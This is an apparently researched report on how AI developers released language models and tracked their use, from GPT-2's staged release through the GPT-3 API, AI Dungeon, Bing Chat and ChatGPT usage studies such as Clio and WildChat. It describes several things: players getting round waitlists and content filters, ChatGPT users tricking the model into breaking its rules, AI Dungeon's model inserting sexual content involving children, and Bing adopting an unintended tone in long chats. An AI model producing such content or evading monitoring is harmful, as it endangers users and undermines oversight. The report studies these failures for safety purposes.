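Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced on June 6 that he had trained his own version with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had worked on it for about 200 hours, using computing power that Google provided free and that he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and that the mystery around the model had made copying it more attractive.

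Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, spoke to Leahy at length about disinformation but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, then told him that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but that before far more powerful systems arrived, AI developers needed a norm of letting one another be cautious. Leahy agreed at once, and on June 13 he announced that he would keep the model private.

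Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much weaker than the original. His *Addendum* (2019) compares the two on three standard tests of word prediction. The scores are perplexities, which grow exponentially with a model's loss, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's model 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

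On August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a working copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, they described themselves as master's students with no experience of language modelling. They had adapted the Grover team's published code, and they estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most tests. They argued that delaying release works only if a model is hard to copy, and that this one was not. They also thought that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

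The students had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and had received no reply. OpenAI also had trouble getting information, later reporting that it had largely failed to find out how far other groups had got. In 2023 people were still downloading the students' rebuilt version of the training data almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

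Google provided free computing for both student projects and also helped the Grover team. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted to show how well its chips trained large models, and that its staff had asked the students to publish quietly. As a cloud provider, Google thus had a commercial reason to help people copy a model that OpenAI was trying to hold back.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that users could steer more easily. Other companies followed OpenAI in withholding models. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 withheld their larger models, though AI21 believed that OpenAI exaggerated the risk. The chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but not its weights. Shevlane concludes that the staged release was a partial success. A malicious person had to wait four to seven months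 to download a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Specialists in language processing mostly disliked the February decision. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised two of their complaints, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was publicity. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a Wikipedia test by 0.8 points. The reaction was made worse because journalists had tried the model before most scientists could.

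Shevlane observes that a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous also implies that the model is a breakthrough, so rivals will suspect it of seeking credit whatever its motives. OpenAI's staff admitted that the staged release was partly symbolic but described real alarm inside the company, though they had a reputation to defend. Still, if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it would not have needed to spend months negotiating contracts with outside researchers or to write a report listing the weaknesses of its own evidence.

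Other critics objected that the policy made science less open. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that not releasing the model was the greatest danger, because researchers would then have no defence ready when an adversary built one. His team reported that its largest model could identify text from Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. OpenAI replied that openness had benefits, but that release also enables misuse and no defence is impenetrable. One of its policy staff added that AI researchers could help with technical detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government, whereas disinformation experts did.

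Both sides had a point, but OpenAI's tight limits on access worked against its own aim. Zellers's group and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models after failing to get the access they needed. A larger partnership programme might have removed one motive for copying, but it would also have increased the risk of a leak, a trade-off that Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged.

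The third complaint was that delay would achieve little. An assistant professor at New York University predicted in the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Working copies took longer than that to appear, and OpenAI had never promised to prevent them. The value of the delay depends on how people used the extra months. Researchers produced new detectors, and a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words raised untrained readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54 to 72 percent. But no detector had met OpenAI's standard by November. In April a member of the policy team had warned Cameron that OpenAI had far too little research to make good decisions.

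Some commentators wanted a longer delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* warned of astroturfing (faking grassroots support), which companies and governments already practised online. It argued that GPT-2 would probably not break the internet but could make it much worse. The obstacle to a longer delay was the falling cost of training. By 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

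Clark reconsidered the decision that year. In an essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he compared it to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

### The limits of "no strong evidence of misuse"

How reassuring this finding is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it occurred. As an invented example, suppose an observer sees a 20 percent chance that amateurs have misused GPT-2, and expects forum monitoring to catch such misuse 80 percent of the time. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance drops to about 5 percent. If the observer sees the same initial chance for a state-backed group, but expects monitoring to catch its misuse only 5 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to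 about 19 percent. The same search can therefore be good evidence about one tier and almost none about another.

OpenAI's finding is fairly strong for the people it could watch, because amateurs who wanted to build a spam tool would probably have asked for help or shared code. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had seen neither code nor documentation for such a tool, and they concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They also expected the staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers. Sophisticated groups, which OpenAI was least able to see, could train their own model, so withholding GPT-2 did the least to stop them.

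The method had other weaknesses. People ran the published versions on their own machines, so OpenAI had no record of prompts or answers. Someone who posted generated comments under a human name would have left traces mainly with the website that hosted them. Readers in the Cornell study did not suspect a machine, and the best detector was too inaccurate to search for such posts at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It was also judging evidence about its own product, a problem that a later proposal would address by having a neutral board oversee staged releases.

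The observation period was short and ended before anyone outside the partnerships had used OpenAI's full model. Disinformation campaigns that used language models came to light in later years, but they involved more capable systems, so they neither confirm nor refute what OpenAI reported about GPT-2 in 2019.

Forum monitoring was also designed to find people who meant harm, but some of GPT-2's faults needed no malicious user. OpenAI tested the model for bias and found, for example, that it usually portrayed criminals as men. It published a summary of these biases when it released the weights. GPT-2's copying of its training data received attention only later. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model, given a short snippet of internet text, reproduced a real man's work address, email, phone and fax numbers. It conservatively estimates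 that at least 0.1 percent of GPT-2's outputs contain long passages copied word for word from the training data. In May 2019 OpenAI had published a set of about 250,000 sample outputs for each size of the model. At that rate, each set would contain at least 250 copied passages.

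## The GPT-3 API, 2020 to 2022: a private beta and unexpected misuse

OpenAI could delay further releases of GPT-2 but could not withdraw a version it had already released. It kept the weights of the much larger GPT-3 to itself and instead offered access through an API, which opened on June 11, 2020 as a private beta limited to applicants OpenAI had accepted. Early participants included Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing.

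OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond if someone misused it. OpenAI admitted that it could not predict everything people would do with the model, so it preferred to start with few users and widen access over time. It said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing.

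### What each safeguard let OpenAI see and stop

Developers needed OpenAI's approval to experiment with the API, and a second approval to open a product to the public. For the second, they filled in a form about the product, its users, its safeguards and the longest text it would accept and produce. They also had to send a short video showing how the product responded to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually answered within two working days. It looked closely at how open-ended a product was, because one that turned any prompt into large amounts of text was especially easy to misuse. Developers could lower the risk by, for instance, restricting the topics or having a person check the output.

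Other safeguards applied after launch. A quota capped the total number of tokens a developer could use, and a rate limit capped how quickly requests could arrive.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI could see | What it could stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Who wanted access, and their stated reasons | Access for applicants it had not accepted | Plans that changed later |
| Product review | Planned features, users and safeguards | A launch | What the public would do with the product |
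| Quota | How much text each developer used | Growth beyond the agreed amount | Harm that needs little text |
| Rate limit | How fast requests came in | Sudden floods of spam | Slow, patient misuse |
| Content filter | Text that resembled hate speech, profanity or sexual content | Individual outputs | Euphemisms, and products exempt from the filter |
| Monitoring | Suspicious patterns in real traffic | A developer's access | Whatever nobody had told it to look for |

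By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading one day's output would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. OpenAI had to rely on software to choose which text people should review. In April, OpenAI said, a new monitoring system found a serious problem in a product the company had been advertising as a success.

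### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is an online fantasy game from Latitude, a Utah start-up, in which players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game on GPT-2 in December 2019 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that anyone could play the GPT-3 version for $10 a month, while tens of thousands of people were applying for access to the API itself.

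People soon noticed that AI Dungeon let them get around the waitlist. Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned in August that many were using the game to test GPT-3's general abilities. To prevent what he called "backdoor access", Latitude had GPT-2 write the first reply whenever a player supplied their own opening. Players could still reach GPT-3, because it took over from the next turn, with roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the story as context. One person told Walton they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the official API.

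Latitude had described its product accurately, but the open-ended text box that made the game enjoyable also let players use it for their own purposes. More than 20,000 people played each day. One told a reporter they had written over a million words with the game, including poetry, *Twilight Zone* parodies and erotica. OpenAI's reviewers could question Latitude about its plans, but they had no such conversation with the players.

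OpenAI could have learned about the sexual content before it supplied GPT-3. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes complaints from the first months of AI Dungeon's GPT-2 version. Some players sought out erotic stories, while others objected that the model introduced sex unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon. Players also reported publicly that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that blocked certain words, but some players found that this improved the erotica, because the model used euphemisms instead. OpenAI still exempted Latitude from the filters that most customers had to use, even though it considered open-ended products like AI Dungeon especially easy to misuse.

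OpenAI and Latitude disagree about how the dispute of 2021 began. OpenAI says its monitoring revealed in April that some players were prompting the game to write about sexual encounters involving children, and that it told Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it noticed players publishing such stories and raised the matter itself. It adds that OpenAI then changed its content policy, and that Latitude had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked ordinary fantasy violence. Both companies had reputations to protect. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives some support to Latitude's account of the rules, since it shows that OpenAI did not add a section on content until November 2021.

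Latitude chose to build its own filter. It began testing the filter on April 26 without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning. The first version also automatically banned some people by mistake, and staff read private stories it had flagged, which angered even players who accepted the ban on sexual content about children.

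Some of the players Latitude punished had not written the offending passages. Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new version, then concluded that OpenAI's base model contained such material too. The game could therefore generate forbidden text in an innocent player's story and get that player banned. Violations recorded in such a product include both misuse by users and failures of the model, and the logs alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

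Latitude would not disclose how many stories contained sexual content. The best public estimate came from a player who had used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories from four days in April. In a sample of 188,000 stories, 31 percent, or about 58,000, contained words that suggested explicit sex. That is far too many for a handful of players to have produced. But a search for words cannot reliably separate stories about adults from stories about children, so the figure is little help in estimating how common the worst material was.

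The dispute showed that OpenAI could force a change after release. Latitude believed a shutdown was a real risk and acted quickly. But OpenAI could then no longer see some of the activity. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes an August 2021 agreement under which requests that triggered OpenAI's filter went to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Latitude stopped manually reading stories the same month and later changed its main supplier. From August, OpenAI would have recorded fewer violations even if players' behavior had not changed.

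Since November 2026, OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by requiring prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. A product does not need approval just because a model powers its features, so a game like AI Dungeon might still not need it.

### The review of March 2022

OpenAI dropped the waitlist on November 18, 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards, including a free content filter, had made this possible. It banned adult content in the same announcement, saying its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, later gave another reason in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. The team had worried about users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots,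 especially among people with mental health problems. Adler wrote this in 2025 while criticising OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, so hindsight may have influenced his emphasis.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews almost two years of the API, four months after it opened to all. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around dangers such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malware. It had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, whose purposes were much more varied than the influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) that had featured most prominently in its risk assessments. The misuse included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently.

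OpenAI had named spam as a danger in 2019 and banned it when the API launched, so it probably misjudged how common spam would be compared with propaganda. Racist role-play is different because it does not need a victim or an audience. Researchers who had studied GPT-2 for signs of misuse mostly asked whether its text could deceive or persuade somebody, but a person acting out a fantasy alone is not deceiving or persuading anyone.

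Existing tests had done little to help OpenAI anticipate this. Many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those that real users wrote, and some left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. Because the company had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, and it came to regret this. The lighter filtering fits Latitude's complaint about the base model.

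OpenAI learned of some welcome uses. Customers used GPT-3 to write copy and summaries faster, and to draw conclusions from large collections of written feedback, which had not been feasible before. OpenAI had heard that these uses eliminated some jobs and created others, but said it did not understand the net effect well.

Readers cannot tell from the review how much misuse there was. "Hundreds of actors" could mean developers, companies or the users of their products, and OpenAI did not break the number down by type of misuse. Five hundred actors would be 1 percent of 50,000 developers but 0.05 percent of a million end users. The mix of cases is also uncertain, because some kinds of misuse are easier to catch. If OpenAI caught 80 percent of spammers and 10 percent of propagandists, its records would show eight spammers for every propagandist even if there were equal numbers of each.

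OpenAI was also reporting on its own product. Its admission that it had misjudged the risks is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent such a mistake. Its claim to have reduced harm compared with a more hands-off approach is less credible, because it published no figures comparing the two. It said it hoped to share statistics on incidents that year, but its threat reports began only in 2024.

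OpenAI also could not see what people did with other models. Ganguli and colleagues noted that by early 2022 anyone could download free language models with up to 20 billion parameters. These were much smaller than GPT-3, but a spammer whom OpenAI had banned might have found them good enough. Customers in good standing could switch too. In a forum thread called *Length of outputs*, one developer pointed out that companies offering features that seemed to break OpenAI's rules might be using less restrictive suppliers for them.

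### The limit on output length

OpenAI made the rule those developers were discussing because it feared propaganda. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI expected propagandists to find a model that wrote long texts useful. It therefore set maximum lengths for generated text. One version of its guidelines, which developers quoted in the forum thread *Content Completer requirements library*, barred tools that generated more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic of the user's choice.

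Such a limit is a nuisance for someone producing articles but hardly affects someone producing comments. A 600-token article would take 20 requests, while a two-sentence comment takes one. The largest version of GPT-3 cost roughly $60 per million tokens, so $60 would buy about 33,000 such comments, excluding the cost of the prompts. Detectors for GPT-2 had also been worst at recognising texts that short.

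OpenAI then ran a pilot study with a small number of customers to find out when it could safely allow longer texts. It found that length limits had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to believe that the greater danger might be short posts that amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it.

The pilot gives good reason to doubt that length limits prevent misuse in general. It is weaker evidence about propaganda, because the handful of customers who had agreed to work with OpenAI probably did not include a covert political campaign. OpenAI did not publish the number of customers or violations, or say how it had made the comparison. Its new belief about short posts was also a forecast, and a study of long texts could not confirm it. OpenAI had already addressed short posts in February 2021, when it clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or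 Instagram posts.

The limit also hindered legitimate developers, some more than others. Newcomers complained in the forum that an established writing tool produced whole paragraphs while they had to stop at 30 tokens. An OpenAI employee replied that older approvals and selected partnerships could explain such exceptions. In January 2022 the company simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article-writing tools.

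Later that year OpenAI stopped approving products in advance. From October, developers who complied with its policies could launch before hearing back from its reviewers. OpenAI also asked them to send an identifier for each end user, which could help it trace a violation to one person instead of suspecting the whole product. On November 9 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI expected this change to prevent misuse more effectively and cause less friction, according to the notice that a developer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

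## ChatGPT: who came and what they used it for

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, three weeks after it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. ChatGPT was a chat window connected to a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for conversation. Anyone who signed up could type whatever they liked, without going through another company's product. OpenAI called it a "research preview" and announced it with a blog post and one tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

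### The launch of November 2022

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. By December 5 ChatGPT had more than a million registered users.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Heaven, 2023), four members of the team explained why they had thought ChatGPT was safe to release. GPT-3.5 had been available through the API for most of the year. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that testing had turned up some unwanted outputs, but that GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. Staff and outside groups had tried to break the model, and trusted users had been given early access. The team worried most that ChatGPT would make things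 up, but their limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than other models, so OpenAI released it.

This argument about marginal risk was reasonable for the model's outputs, but it did not consider who would read them. Until then, most people had encountered GPT-3 only through other companies' products. A programmer who knows that a language model invents facts will check its answer, but someone who takes it for an encyclopedia may not. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, but was easier to access and better at working out what people wanted.

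The number of users surprised the team more than the kinds of misuse. Leike admitted that they did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. They had known that people could trick the model into breaking its rules, but according to Agarwal, its popularity made known faults urgent. John Schulman, a co-founder, had also underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's political opinions, and thought that better choices in collecting training data could have reduced the problem.

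OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, so it could correct some of this. By March 2023 it had updated ChatGPT several times, adding successful attacks to the training data so that the model would learn to resist them. Leike said the company relied heavily on monitoring because it was "very hard to foresee everything that will actually happen".

### Bing's first week

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat feature, built on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT, to its search engine Bing. It gave access only to selected testers, in more than 169 countries. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71 percent of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up.

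Microsoft had built a search tool, but some testers used it for company and amusement. Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision" this use, which it called "social entertainment", and mentioned a few two-hour chats. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone that Microsoft had not designed. The company suggested that this happened because long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and because the model tended to mirror the user's tone. It told testers that most of them would not run into the problem.

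Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune on February 18 that Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to reassure the public because of "unnerving interactions." Microsoft announced in a follow-up post, *Updates to Chat*, that it was limiting testers to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It noted that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

That percentage depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. Suppose that 10 conversations in 1,000 have 50 messages each and the other 990 have six each. The long ones are 1 percent of conversations but almost 8 percent of messages. They may also account for most of the trouble, which neither percentage measures. Microsoft could impose the limit immediately because it ran the service, but the limit also ended long chats for people who were just enjoying them.

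### A million conversations that nobody read

ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users a year after its release, almost 350 million after two years and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. These figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two universities. They are counts of accounts, or of browsers for people who had not logged in, so the number of individuals was somewhat lower.

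To find out what these people used ChatGPT for, the team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A program removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The context helps with messages like "10 more", which makes sense if the user has just asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers. No researcher read any of these messages. To check the method, the team compared the models' labels with human judgements on a public collection of conversations.

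Sampling one message per conversation counts a two-hour chat the same as a single question about a recipe. This is sensible for measuring what people come for, but it gives little weight to the long sessions that had caused Microsoft's trouble.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
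| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

OpenAI began by selling GPT-3 to businesses, but most use of ChatGPT was unrelated to paid work. Non-work messages rose from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while non-work messages grew eightfold.

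Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role-play 0.4 percent. An earlier ranking put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think it was unrepresentative because its author collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people write about what they find remarkable. Even so, if the 1.9 percent share held in June 2025, when users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, roughly 50 million messages a day concerned relationships or personal reflection.

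### How the users changed

ChatGPT's first users were not representative of its later ones. In the months after launch, about 80 percent of active users with classifiable first names had typically masculine ones. By June 2025, the figure was 48 percent. Among adults who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 percent of messages. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Relative to each region's July 2023 level, the number of users had grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

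The shift away from work came mostly from people who already had accounts, and the earliest group's use changed almost exactly in line with everyone else's. So even if OpenAI had recruited a representative group of testers in 2022, a study of their first month would have missed much of what they did later. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in each group's use partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering what the existing ones could do.

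OpenAI later reported that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall.

New features also attracted new uses. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI added better image generation, and stayed well above their old level after the initial excitement faded. Nobody could have estimated that demand by counting earlier requests, because the chatbot did not yet have the feature.

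### Clio and the uses nobody listed

Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into 24 categories that OpenAI had written in advance. A developer that wants to discover unexpected uses needs a method that does not start from a list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, which they built at Anthropic for its chatbot Claude.

Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad ones, so that an analyst can start with a broad group such as "writing" and narrow down to a small one such as dark comedy.

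To protect privacy, Clio instructs the model to leave private information out of both the summaries and the group descriptions. It also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any description that still reveals something private. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, the team found no private information in the remaining descriptions. To test accuracy, they invented 19,476 conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

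In a million conversations from individual Claude accounts, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10 percent. Writing, research and education were also common. Smaller categories included dream interpretation, traffic modelling and requests for Claude to act as the Dungeon Master of a fantasy game, much as players of AI Dungeon had used GPT-3. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than those in English to be about elderly care.

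Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that produced search engine spam with the free version of Claude, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Each conversation might have passed for ordinary marketing on its own, but the pattern was visible across many accounts.

Users of ChatGPT and Claude differ enough that it is risky to generalize from one company's figures to another's product. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, but for a third of work-related conversations with Claude in a separate Anthropic study. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of all messages and the second is a share of work-related conversations only. Chatterji and colleagues think differences between the users explain part of it. They also suspect that programmers were moving from ChatGPT to tools that use OpenAI's models through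 the API, which their sample did not include. The fall in technical help on ChatGPT may therefore have happened because programmers switched tools, not because they asked for less help.

### A test in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

Even if the global figures are accurate, they may describe few individual users well. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, tested this with conversations that OpenAI had not selected. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. Participants stated their age and gender and exported their whole ChatGPT history, for a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

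When the researchers applied OpenAI's own categories, the results resembled its global averages. Practical guidance was the most common use, at 28.8 percent, followed by seeking information at 22 percent and writing at 21.5 percent. Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations, depending on the country.

They then grouped each country's conversations without a fixed list of categories, as Clio does, and the results differed by country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2 percent. Health and wellness came first in India and Brazil. Current affairs ranked second in Nigeria, self-reflection was prominent only in Brazil, and religious questions formed a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Global averages described the broad categories fairly well but hid these differences within them. A category like "practical guidance" is of limited help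 to a developer deciding what to test if it covers both exam revision and a question about symptoms.

The researchers also measured how often people shared feelings or reflections, which they called "expressing". They compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. The share of conversations labelled as expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points, and it rose for 81 percent of these users. By the end of the period, the share was about a fifth in every country.

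That level is too high. When a person checked a sample of the conversations the software had labelled this way, only 35 percent of the labels were correct. The software found 78 percent of the true cases. If those rates hold throughout, a measured share of 20 percent implies a true share of about 9 percent (0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). The rise is harder to dismiss, because it appeared within the histories of the same people. They may have learned that sharing personal details brings better answers, or newer models may have led them to share more.

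One of the researchers read 400 of the mislabelled conversations and found that nearly all included a practical request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. Both would probably fall under advice or information in OpenAI's topic list. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 percent for relationships and personal reflection is therefore a poor measure of how often people confide in ChatGPT, and a worse measure of emotional reliance on it.

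The participants were not typical of their countries. Two thirds were men, all did paid tasks online, and all were willing to sell researchers a copy of their chats. Recruiting such people probably exaggerated interest in earning money online, a leading topic in India and Pakistan.

### WildChat and the price of free access

Outside researchers cannot reanalyse the conversations behind OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures, so many use WildChat, a public dataset whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to record and publish the conversations anonymously. Its largest version runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and includes each conversation's date, language and country.

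The offer appealed to people who wanted a free chatbot and did not mind others reading their conversations. It had little appeal for people who were satisfied with an account they already had or who wanted to keep something private. Tamkin and colleagues found that an unusually large number of WildChat's users wanted prompts for image generators. Most users also had few conversations. One version of the dataset contains 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users, fewer than two each on average, while the people who donated their histories in the four-country study averaged 162. WildChat is therefore of little use for studying how a person's habits develop.

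*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared WildChat with conversations that people had chosen to share through public links. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05 percent of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, and 2.9 percent of those in the shared conversations. Yan and colleagues argue that people behave better when they know researchers are watching, but that would lower the rate in WildChat. WildChat's anonymity and free access may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits, or people may rarely share their worst conversations. Neither collection shows the rate among ordinary users.

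Such figures are hard to interpret. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero et al., 2026) classified most of 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat as work-related, whereas OpenAI's global figure for June 2025 was 27 percent. The paper counted academic and other productive tasks as work, while OpenAI asked only about employment. The Australians in WildChat may also differ from other Australians, or Australians may use ChatGPT for work more than people elsewhere do.

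### What is missing from the counts

| Source | Whose conversations it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Logged-in adults with personal ChatGPT accounts | Business and API use, people who opted out of training, declared minors, banned accounts, deleted chats |
| Clio's study of Claude | Individual Free and Pro accounts | Business and API use, and groups too small to keep |
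| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Paid volunteers in four countries | People unwilling to share their history, and people who use AI through other apps |
| WildChat | People who accepted free access in return for being recorded | Anyone who wanted privacy or already had what they needed |

Some of these omissions bias the results in a known direction. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated continuation of the 2025 study, acknowledges that it probably understates business and technical use because it excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. The effect of leaving out people who opted out of training is harder to guess, because they may simply care about privacy or may have more to hide.

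Excluding banned accounts matters most for anyone studying misuse, because it removes the people OpenAI had already caught. The remaining users include people who broke the rules without being noticed, and the categories do little to expose them. OpenAI gives "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of a request to perform a task. A fraudster polishing a message from a fictitious bank could type the same request, and the classifier would correctly record it as editing. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe users' true intentions and have only a model's estimate of them.

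### Using the data to prepare the next release

Usage data are most helpful for common uses. A developer preparing a new model can see that it should test tutoring, health questions and translation at least as carefully as programming, in many languages and in conversations that mix a personal story with a request. Such a list goes out of date quickly, since writing's share of use fell by a third in a year.

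The data contain much less about whether anyone was harmed. Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge whether users seemed satisfied, based on their next messages. Self-expression scored highest of all the topics, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. A person can be pleased with a reply that is bad for them, so a high satisfaction score is weak evidence of safety.

A sample of messages can miss rare harmful uses, just as a small trial can. If one message in a million asked for help with a serious crime, ChatGPT would have received about 2,600 such messages a day in June 2025. The first version of Signals used 100,000 messages a month, which would have had roughly a 10 percent chance of including at least one. The study's 1.1 million messages would have had about a two-in-three chance. Any such message in the sample would have been grouped with hundreds of thousands of others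 under a heading such as seeking information, because none of the 24 categories is for harm.

OpenAI protects privacy by adding random noise to the Signals figures, so that nobody can tell whether any particular message was in the data, and by merging rare work activities into an "other" category. These measures are good reasons to trust the company with publishing averages, but they make a single dangerous request even harder to find. Clio could detect the spam network because its many accounts did similar things. If one person asked for help with a single crime, the request would either fall in a group too small for Clio to keep or be lost in a larger one, such as questions about chemistry homework.

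## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: harm in ordinary conversations

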